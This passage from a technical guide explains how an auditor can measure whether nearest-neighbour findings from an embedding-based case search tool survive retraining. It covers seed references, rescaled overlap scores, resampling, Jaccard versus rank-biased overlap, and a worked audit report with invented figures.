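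The most stable number of dimensions wasn't always among the best for prediction. Schumacher and colleagues resampled the runs 10,000 times, each time finding the most stable number of dimensions and testing whether its accuracy was within 0.01 of the best. For most combinations of method, dataset and stability measure, it was within that margin in nearly all resamples or in almost none. When the most stable and most accurate numbers of dimensions differed, the most stable could be either higher or lower. With ASNE on two of the datasets, neighbour agreement continued to rise after accuracy had levelled off.

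High stability can be a sign of a bad model. Tuning GraphSAGE separately for 4,096 dimensions on the Wikipedia network raised the Jaccard agreement between models from 0.185 to 0.444 but lowered accuracy from 0.204 to 0.164. A classifier built on the tuned embeddings assigned the most common class to at least 95% of the test pages.

Runs of ASNE, node2vec or VERSE generally needed more dimensions to agree well on larger synthetic networks, at least when agreement was measured after the best rotation. An auditor therefore can't reuse a seed reference from another method, or even from a smaller version of the same model.

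### When the rescaled score misleads

A rescaled score can be near 1 even when the recipe produces very different neighbours from one seed to the next. If the observed overlap is 0.35 and the seed reference is 0.36, the rescaled score is 0.97, but caseworkers still lose about two thirds of the precedents they used to see. The low seed reference also means that the neighbours named in the first audit depended largely on the seed. The auditor should always print the raw overlap and the seed reference beside the rescaled score.

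If the seed reference is close to the chance floor, a small error in either can greatly change the rescaled score. With a floor of 0.01 and an observed overlap of 0.05, the score is 1.33 if the reference is 0.04 and 0.80 if it is 0.06.

Scores can also exceed 1 because the new recipe is less sensitive to the seed than the old one, or because the developer started the new model from the old model's weights, giving the two models a shared starting point that independently trained models lack. The runs behind the seed reference should therefore vary whatever the retraining varied. If the developer retrains only the final stage, all the reference runs should start from the same earlier weights.

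The seed reference is too strict for some methods. The matrix factorisation method that Hellrich and colleagues tested has no random step, so its seed reference is exactly 1, but its neighbours still changed when the training articles did. If the new model uses newer data, a score below 1 may be due only to the change in data, which the office may have wanted.

### Seed and version values for current models

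None of the studies cited here reports the neighbour agreement between copies of a current text or image embedding model trained with different seeds, or between successive versions of one. Published reference values would save an auditor several training runs.

Some recent studies do repeat the training, but they report benchmark scores rather than neighbour agreement. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) used a second seed to train a small add-on for two sizes of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a model for text and images. The averages on a document search benchmark changed by 0.09 points for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger. The three additional seeds in *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* also gave nearly identical benchmark averages. Both studies adapted an existing model, so even neighbour scores from these runs would not capture the variation from the original training.

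*Context Staircase* (2026) trained a network with ten seeds, keeping the data, architecture and settings fixed. It reports that changing the seed could visibly change the final arrangement of the token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words or pieces of words. This result comes from networks with unusually small starting weights and doesn't give a usable reference for a released text model.

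The closest substitute for a seed reference is the overlap between two sizes of OpenLlama, about 0.6 for the single nearest neighbour, but those models differ in more than their seed. If the developer can't supply repeat trainings, the auditor can still report the raw overlap, but she can't say whether it is low for that training recipe.

### Which cases and which trainings

An error bar on an overlap can describe uncertainty from the choice of audited cases or from the choice of training runs. Another sample of cases would give a slightly different average.

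*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of sentence embeddings for ancient languages, separately estimates the variation due to the test sentences and the variation due to the training seed. It resampled the test sentences 1,000 times, which gave margins of about 0.01 to 0.03 on its detection and search scores. It also retrained one model with three seeds and reported how much each score varied. The intervals in *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) cover only the choice of test items, and the paper warns that a model retrained with another seed could score outside them.

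The error from sampling cases is easy to estimate. If the overlaps of single cases have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the auditor scores 400 cases, the standard error is 0.25/√400, or about 0.013, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.025. With 10,000 cases, the margin falls to 0.005. Scoring more cases doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, so a large audit of one pair of models can have a very narrow error bar that doesn't show how much the result would change with another training run.

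To resample cases, the auditor draws audited cases with replacement and averages their existing scores. She shouldn't resample the pool and rebuild the neighbour lists, because exact copies of cases in the new pool would raise the overlap. If the archive has several decisions per claimant, she should draw claimants and keep all their audited decisions together. If she scored every decision in the archive and wants to describe only that archive, her average has no sampling error from the choice of cases.

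### Pairs that share a model

R models form R(R − 1)/2 pairs. Five models give 10 pairs, the 16 runs in one experiment by Rettenmeier give 120, and 30 runs give 435. These pairs aren't independent, because each model appears in R − 1 of them. If one of five models is unusual, it lowers four of the ten scores.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each pair's score is a common average plus one effect for each of the two models, with standard deviation σₐ, and an effect specific to the pair, with standard deviation σₑ. The variance of the average score over all pairs is then

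4σₐ²/R + 2σₑ²/(R(R − 1))

The first term usually dominates, and it shrinks with the number of models, not the number of pairs. With invented values of 0.02 for σₐ and 0.01 for σₑ, the standard error of the seed reference is 0.018 for five models and 0.007 for 30. Treating the pairs as independent would give 0.009 and 0.001.

The resampling method of Schumacher and colleagues avoids this mistake by drawing whole models. With five models, a draw might be A, A, B, D, E. The pairs AB, AD and AE then count twice, and BD, BE and DE count once. AA is left out because a model always agrees perfectly with itself. On average, a fifth of the pairs in such a draw are self-pairs, so including them would raise a seed reference of 0.60 to about 0.68. With only three models there are three pairs, and printing all three scores is more honest than calculating an interval.

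To cover both kinds of uncertainty, the auditor resamples both models and cases in each round. She computes the observed score and the seed reference on the same resampled cases, then recalculates the rescaled score. After 1,000 rounds, she takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This still treats the new model as fixed. If the developer trained it only once, resampling cannot show how a second training run would have scored.

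To judge whether the new model is unusual, the auditor should compare its overlap with the spread of individual pairs, not with the standard error of their average. In the invented example, individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.03. With 30 models and a seed reference of 0.64, an overlap of 0.61 is about four standard errors below the reference but only one standard deviation below it, so it isn't unusual.

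She can also use a simple ranking test. She scores how closely the new model and R extra models from the old recipe each agree with the old model. If the new model were another run of that recipe, it would have the lowest score with probability 1/(R + 1), ignoring ties. That probability is 17% with five extra models and 5% with 19. Few offices could afford to train a large model 19 times, so most audits can identify only changes clearly larger than the variation between a handful of runs.

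### Resampling the training documents

Antoniak and Mimno (2018) extended this idea from seeds to training data in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*. They trained four kinds of word embedding on six collections of court opinions, newspaper articles and forum posts. They ran each method 50 times with the documents in a fixed order, in a shuffled order, and in a bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample draws as many documents as the collection holds, with replacement, so it repeats some and leaves out about 37%.

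Bootstrap samples made word similarities more variable for all four methods. In opinions from one US appeals court, no word was among the ten nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" in all seven runs the paper lists. One run suggested that the judges associated pregnancy with viability and abortion, and another that they associated it with prisons and family visits. For some words, two runs had no neighbours in common.

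*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) describes a limit of this method. A rare word that many documents use in the same way can look stable even if the model represents it poorly, because every sample contains similar evidence about it. A word that is common in only a few documents looks unstable, because many samples leave most of those documents out.

When an audit covers a new version trained on new data, models trained on different samples of the old archive can supply a second reference. If the old and new versions agree about as well as these models agree with each other, the neighbours have changed no more than they would from ordinary variation in the documents. Training a large model many times is rarely practical, but a developer may be able to repeat the final stage.

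Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging similarities over many bootstrap samples, especially for small collections. That suits their purpose of learning about the people who wrote the documents. An auditor of a search tool has to report the neighbours from the one model that caseworkers use, even if an average over 50 models would be more stable.

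## Testing the findings and choosing which score to report

The agreement scores all compare neighbour lists, and none shows whether a particular finding still holds. The auditor can check this by repeating the audit on the retrained model and counting the findings that have changed.

### Rerunning the audit

She first rewrites each finding from the old report as a statement that is either true or false. If the old report called two precedents the "closest" to a refused claim, she has to decide whether they must still be in first and second place or only among the ten results that caseworkers see. For a finding about neighbourhood share, she has to set a threshold, such as more than half or at least eight in ten. For a finding about ordering, she has to name two cases, and she can then check it by comparing two distances. She should make these choices before she looks at the new lists, because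 otherwise she could pick whichever reading makes more findings hold.

An auditor who rechecks only the old findings would miss new ones. Suppose the first audit flagged 50 claims because at least eight of each claim's ten neighbours came from one district. Under the retrained model, the same rule might again flag 50 claims, of which only 35 were on the first list. The auditor should then report 15 lost findings and 15 new ones, even though the total is unchanged.

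Audits also tend to report their most extreme cases, some of which are extreme partly by chance in one training run and would be closer to the average in any other. To allow for this, the auditor can test the same findings on the models trained for the seed reference. Both tests include the effect of having picked extreme cases, so if 25% of the findings change under the new version and 22% change under a new seed, the new version has added little change of its own.

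Testing only a few findings gives a rough estimate of how often findings change. If the auditor tests 30 findings and none changes, the rate of change among similar findings could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence.

*Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* ran an early test of this kind. It trained word2vec, GloVe and fastText (which also uses the letter sequences inside words) three times each with different seeds, then ran eight standard bias tests, which measure, for example, whether flower names are closer to pleasant words than insect names are. Across seeds, results on the same test differed by at most 0.03 for fastText, 0.24 for word2vec and 0.29 for GloVe. FastText also had by far the highest neighbour overlap between seeds, about 0.9 in one experiment where the other two methods stayed below 0.6 even after long training.

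A finding can be stable across seeds and still be wrong. One of the eight tests compared how strongly mental and physical diseases are associated with words for "temporary" and "permanent". FastText's results ranged only from −0.94 to −0.93, so changing the seed would not have revealed the problem. GloVe and word2vec reversed the finding, with results between 1.2 and 1.43, and an earlier experiment with human subjects had also found a positive association.

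In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) directly compared the answers of models that fill gaps in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "France has capital Paris". They trained each model five times with different seeds. For a model called RotatE on one dataset, the usual accuracy score varied by only about 0.001 between runs, yet two runs shared on average only 4.3 of their ten best answers to a query. For most combinations of model and dataset, about 40% or more of the top answers differed between runs, so adding those answers to the database would produce a noticeably different database each time.

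Méroué and colleagues also varied one source of randomness at a time, such as the starting weights or the order of the training data. Each source alone caused about as much instability as all of them together. Training with the same seeds on a different model of graphics processor caused a similar amount. A developer who fixes the seed but trains on different hardware should therefore expect many neighbours to change.

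Overlap is still useful alongside the rerun, because the rerun tests only what the first audit reported. Overlap covers every audited case, including those that nobody wrote a finding about. It also takes much less work when checking a finding requires someone to open and read the files.

### What overlap guarantees

For neighbourhood-share findings, overlap limits how much can have changed. Let s be the share of a case's old neighbours that have some label, and o the case's overlap at k. As noted earlier, the share can fall by at most 1 − o, so a majority is certain to survive if

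s − (1 − o) > 1/2

Suppose nine of a claim's ten neighbours come from one district, and seven of the ten remain after retraining. The district's new share is at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so it keeps its majority whatever the three replacements are. If only six remain, the share could be as low as 0.5, which is not a majority. If a finding uses a threshold other than 1/2, the auditor compares the lowest possible share with that threshold instead. For a finding of "at least" the threshold, a share equal to it is enough.

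The guarantee holds only for labels that retraining doesn't change, such as a claimant's district, which is recorded in the file. If the retrained system predicts the label, as with a risk score, the share can change even when the overlap is 1.

The auditor also has to apply the test to each case separately, because the average can be good even when many cases fail. Suppose every audited claim has nine of its ten neighbours from one district, and mean overlap is 0.70, the same value that guaranteed the majority for a single claim. If a quarter of the claims kept all ten neighbours and the rest kept six, up to three quarters of the claims could have lost their majority.

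For an average, the limit is 1 minus the mean overlap. For a difference between two groups, the limit is the sum of the two groups' limits. If the mean overlap is 0.80 in each group, that sum is 0.40, so based on the overlap alone, a gap of 0.30 could grow to 0.70 or become a gap of 0.10 in the other direction.

The share of neighbours with a given outcome can stay the same even when overlap is low. Suppose a claim's ten neighbours are eight refusals and two grants, and retraining replaces six of the refusals with other refusals and both grants with other grants. The overlap is only 0.2, but the share of refusals is still 0.8. A narrow majority can also change when overlap is high. At k = 5, a claim with three refusals and two grants among its neighbours might lose one refusal and gain one grant. The overlap is 0.8, but most of the neighbours are now grants.

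The outcome depends on which neighbours arrive and which leave. If the departing neighbours have the label as often as the old list did, and the newcomers have it with frequency q, the new share is

o × s + (1 − o) × q

If s is 0.9 and the overlap is 0.2, the new share is 0.90 when q is 0.9, 0.58 when q is 0.5 and 0.26 when q is 0.1. At an overlap this low, the auditor learns much more from counting the new neighbours' labels than from the overlap.

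For named-neighbour findings, overlap gives the exact share of named neighbours that remain if the audit named every neighbour on the list. An overlap of 0.8 at k = 10 then means that eight of the ten named precedents remain. If the audit named only the two closest, the same overlap doesn't show whether either of them remains.

### How well agreement predicts changed results

An auditor also needs evidence to judge how far to rely on overlap. Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that two models can produce similar outputs from dissimilar vectors, and different outputs from vectors that seem similar.

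The first thorough test was *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020). It varied the dimensions and numerical precision of the embeddings trained on the two versions of Wikipedia, then trained classifiers on each to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, or to find names in text. It then tested how well five measures of change ranked pairs of embeddings by the percentage of predictions that differed. The table gives the range of rank correlations over three tasks and three embedding methods.

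| Measure of change | Rank correlation with changed predictions |
|---|---|
| Neighbours lost (1 − overlap at 5) | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| Eigenspace instability | 0.68 to 0.84 |
| Distance moved after the best rotation | 0.16 to 0.70 |
| 1 − eigenspace overlap | 0.01 to 0.63 |
| Difference between all inner products | −0.40 to 0.56 |

Eigenspace instability compares the main directions in which the two sets of vectors vary. For linear regression, the study proved that this measure equals the expected disagreement between predictions. Overlap has no such proof but usually did slightly better. Using overlap at 5 to choose the more stable of two settings gave the wrong answer 11% to 23% of the time.

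These correlations are probably higher than an auditor should expect. The embeddings ranged from 25 dimensions at one bit per number to 800 dimensions at full precision, and such different pairs are fairly easy to rank. An auditor usually compares one pair of models of similar quality. An auditor also can't use a rank correlation to convert an overlap of 0.42 into a number of changed predictions.

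In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures, including Jaccard at k, on image, language and graph models. One of their six tests resembles an audit after retraining. They trained ten models that differed only in their seeds and checked whether pairs with less similar vectors also had less similar outputs. Jaccard's correlation with the difference in outputs was 0.36 for one image classifier, 0.42 for one graph network and 0.54 for BERT, a language model from 2018.

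Across all six tests, Jaccard did best on image models, the neighbour-based measures as a group did well on graphs, and CKA did best on language models, but no measure did well everywhere. One test checked whether a measure could separate models trained on correct labels from models trained on partly or fully random labels. Jaccard did this perfectly for the image classifier but scored only 0.35 for BERT, where another measure reached 0.99.

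Later tests give weaker support. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tests new measures on the benchmark and reports results for both BERT and SmolLM2, a newer and larger language model. Jaccard's correlation with the difference in outputs was 0.54 for BERT but 0.24 for SmolLM2. Distance correlation, which uses all pairs of cases, scored 0.51 for BERT and 0.57 for SmolLM2. A new measure that combines several layers scored 0.38 for BERT and 0.74 for SmolLM2. The results for the two models aren't quite comparable, because the BERT models came from separately seeded pre-training runs, while the SmolLM2 models all started from the same pre-trained copy. Many current text embedding models are built on language models of SmolLM2's type, so Jaccard's lower figure may be the better guide for them.

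In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) studied pairs of image classifiers trained to resist deliberate tampering. They compared the images on which two classifiers agreed with those on which they disagreed. If changed neighbours caused changed predictions, the second group should have had far fewer neighbours in common. Jaccard at 10 was lower for that group, but the difference between the medians was less than one neighbour. Three measures of global similarity were slightly higher for the images on which the classifiers disagreed. The disagreement came mostly from the final layer, which turns vectors into classes, and it shrank when the team retrained only that layer. They recommend using similarity scores for exploration and confirming any conclusions with further experiments.

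A benefits office might also use its embeddings to make decisions, such as which claims to send to a fraud team. If the developer has also retrained the part that makes those decisions, many of them could change even though the neighbour lists are nearly the same. The auditor therefore has to rerun the decisions.

Schumacher and colleagues also trained classifiers on their network embeddings and measured how often two runs predicted different classes for the same node. Neighbour agreement and prediction agreement often rose and fell together as the number of dimensions changed. But most of these shared trends disappeared when the researchers adjusted the disagreement for the classifiers' error rates. Part of the link may therefore be due to accuracy, since two classifiers that are nearly always right can rarely disagree.

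High similarity seems to be more informative than low similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that two models with very similar vectors almost always performed about equally well on a task, but models with dissimilar vectors often did too, since a task needs only some of the information in a vector. Its similarity score is of a different kind, based on how well one set of vectors predicts the other. Still, the pattern resembles the limit on label shares, where a high overlap can show that a finding holds in both spaces but a low overlap doesn't settle whether it does.

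*To Align or Not To Align* found that pairs of models with more shared neighbours were easier to combine, either by matching images to captions or by merging the weights of two networks. The relationship held with k at 10, 20, 50 and 100. This is good evidence that overlap measures something real about two models, but it doesn't show that overlap predicts whether an auditor's findings will be stable.

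Agreement also varies systematically from case to case. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, compared the 50 nearest neighbours of each image in three image models. A small network given an image's vector from only one of the models predicted the image's overlap fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.75. Low overlap was only weakly linked to an image being harder to classify. The average rank correlation over nine datasets was 0.18, so in about 59 of 100 pairs of images, the one with lower overlap was also harder to classify. These were different models, not retrained versions of one, but the result is a good reason to publish the spread of overlap over cases. The weak link is also a reason not to treat a case's low overlap as proof that the model handles that case badly.

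None of these studies counted how many audit findings changed after retraining, so none gives an overlap threshold above which an auditor can skip rerunning the audit.

### Which score suits which finding

The score should match the type of finding that the audit reported.

| Type of finding | Score to report | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Named-neighbour | Overlap at the audit's own k | Whether the particular named cases stayed |
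| Neighbourhood-share | Overlap at the audit's own k, with the survival test for each case | Which labels the newcomers have |
| Ordering, near the top | Overlap at 1, or rank-biased overlap (RBO) | The order of cases further down |

For the first two types, k has to be the number of neighbours the audit used. If the audit averaged over 25 neighbours, overlap at 10 doesn't limit how much that average could change, because the 11th to 25th neighbours could all be different.

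Overlap at 1 is the share of cases that kept their nearest neighbour. For those cases, every finding that the nearest neighbour is closer than some other case still holds. Overlap at a larger k is also of some use, because a precedent on both the old and new lists is still closer than one on neither. Overlap gives no information about the order of two precedents that are both on the list.

RBO gives a guarantee about the nearest neighbour too. When two lists have different cases in first place, the overlap at depth 1 is 0, and the score loses all the weight of that depth, which is 1 − p. Such a case can score at most p. Any case that scores above p has therefore kept its nearest neighbour. For the average over cases, written R, the share of cases that kept their nearest neighbour is at least

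(R − p) / (1 − p)

With p at 0.9, an average RBO of 0.95 guarantees only that at least half the cases kept their nearest neighbour. The true share could be much higher, and overlap at 1 gives it exactly. Overlap at 1 is therefore the better choice if all the findings about order concern the nearest neighbour, while RBO suits findings spread over the first few ranks.

Trustworthiness and continuity have the narrower use of showing whether the lost and new neighbours were near misses. If the lost precedents now rank 11th to 15th, the office could restore most of them by showing 15 results, but this won't work if they rank in the hundreds. Neither score is a good test of whether a finding survived, because both can be close to 1 even when every listed neighbour has changed.

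### Jaccard or RBO as the main score

There is a reasonable case for putting Jaccard first. Much of the published evidence uses it, including the ReSi benchmark, so an auditor who reports Jaccard can compare her result with more studies. Jaccard is also the better score when a search tool returns every decision above some similarity instead of a fixed number, because it works for lists of different lengths.

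Jaccard's advantages mostly disappear when the lists are of equal length. Méroué and colleagues considered Jaccard but chose overlap because it is easier to interpret. Jaccard averaged over cases also reflects how concentrated the losses are, but a table of shared neighbours per case shows that more clearly. Overlap also leads directly to the survival test.

Another advantage of Jaccard is that 1 minus Jaccard behaves like a distance, so an auditor can chain comparisons. With lists of equal length, 1 minus overlap does too. For example, if version 2 kept on average 80% of version 1's neighbours, and version 3 kept 70% of version 2's, then version 3 must have kept at least 50% of version 1's, because the losses of 20% and 30% can add up to at most 50%.

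The argument for RBO is that people read results from the top, so a change in first place matters more than one in tenth. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), which describes a model that chooses genes for laboratory experiments, used RBO to compare each gene's 100 nearest neighbours before and after training. Giving the top of the list more weight makes sense with that many neighbours. For one type of starting embedding, the median score stayed above 0.95. Another type barely changed but performed poorly, so the study did not treat stability as a sign of quality.

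For an audit, RBO has two drawbacks as the main score. It falls when the same neighbours appear in a different order, which doesn't affect a finding about the share of refusals among ten decisions. And a reader can't interpret a score of 0.62 without knowing p and how the software handled the unseen part of the list. Méroué and colleagues also computed RBO and, as with overlap, concluded that the models were unstable. An auditor whose findings mostly concern the first one or two results should still use RBO or overlap at 1 as the main score.

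The report should include the formula for whichever score it uses, because the name alone can be ambiguous. For example, *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses the name "k-NN overlap" for a score computed with the Jaccard formula.

### A worked report

All the figures in this example are invented. A benefits office has 2,000 decisions in its archive, and its search tool shows ten results. Last year's audit produced 120 findings. The developer has since released a new version of the embedding model, trained on newer data. The auditor scores all 2,000 decisions with k = 10, and her null run gives an overlap of exactly 1.

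The overlap between the old and the new version is 0.42. The chance floor is 0.005 and the shared-hub floor is 0.03, so popular decisions account for only a small part of the agreement. The developer also trained five more models with the old recipe and new seeds. Together with the original, they give a seed reference of 0.55, with single pairs ranging from 0.52 to 0.58. The shared-hub floor between these six models is also 0.03.

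She uses the shared-hub floor for the rescaled score, because it is the higher of the two floors:

(0.42 − 0.03) / (0.55 − 0.03) = 0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75

With the chance floor, the result would be 0.76. The new version agrees with the old one less than a model retrained with the old recipe would. Its overlap of 0.42 is far below that of the lowest pair in the reference, so a new seed is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The ranking test cannot establish this by itself with only five extra models.

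The auditor then counts how many neighbours each decision kept:

| Neighbours kept | Decisions | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 6% |
| 1 or 2 | 390 | 19.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 600 | 30% |
| 5 or 6 | 540 | 27% |
| 7 or 8 | 270 | 13.5% |
| 9 or 10 | 80 | 4% |

About a quarter of the decisions, 510 in all, kept two neighbours or fewer. She lists them in an appendix because a caseworker who searches from one of them will see almost entirely new precedents. The mean Jaccard score for the same neighbour lists is 0.30, but she leaves it out of the summary so that nobody confuses it with the overlap.

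Continuity is 0.990, which means the lost neighbours missed the new list by 34 places on average. A few distant cases raise that average, and the median is only eight places. Half of the lost precedents therefore now rank between 11th and 18th, so the office could recover many of them by showing 20 results.

Next she reruns the 120 findings on the new version and on each of the five extra models:

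| Type of finding | Findings | Changed under the new version | Changed under a new seed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named-neighbour | 60 | 33 | 24 |
| Neighbourhood-share | 40 | 6 | 5 |
| Ordering | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 120 | 44 | 32 |

In the rerun, 34 of the 40 neighbourhood-share findings still held, even though the overlap was only 0.42. Each finding claimed that a majority of a decision's ten neighbours came from one district, and originally nine of them did. The survival test could guarantee only the seven findings whose decisions had kept at least seven neighbours. More findings held because most of the new neighbours came from the same districts as the precedents they replaced. With only 40 findings, the 15% that changed has a 95% interval from about 7% to 29%, so the auditor can't tell whether the new version changed more of them than a new seed would.

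More than half of the named-neighbour findings have changed, but on average 24 of the 60 would change under a new seed alone. Many of the precedents in last year's report were named partly because of the seed, and the auditor should add a note to that report saying so. Repeating the whole audit procedure also produces 38 findings that weren't in last year's report.

The rescaled score of 0.75 needs care in the summary. It doesn't mean that three quarters of the neighbours stayed or that three quarters of the findings hold. The auditor also can't attribute the 12 additional changed findings to the newer data, since the developer trained the new version only once and may have changed other things too. She can write:

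After retraining, a decision keeps on average 4.2 of its ten nearest decisions (overlap at 10 of 0.42 among 2,000 decisions), compared with 5.5 when the developer retrains the old version with a new random seed. Of last year's 120 findings, 44 no longer hold, whereas a new seed alone would change about 32. The 44 include 33 of the 60 findings that name particular precedents. Of the 40 findings about the districts of neighbouring decisions, 34 still hold.
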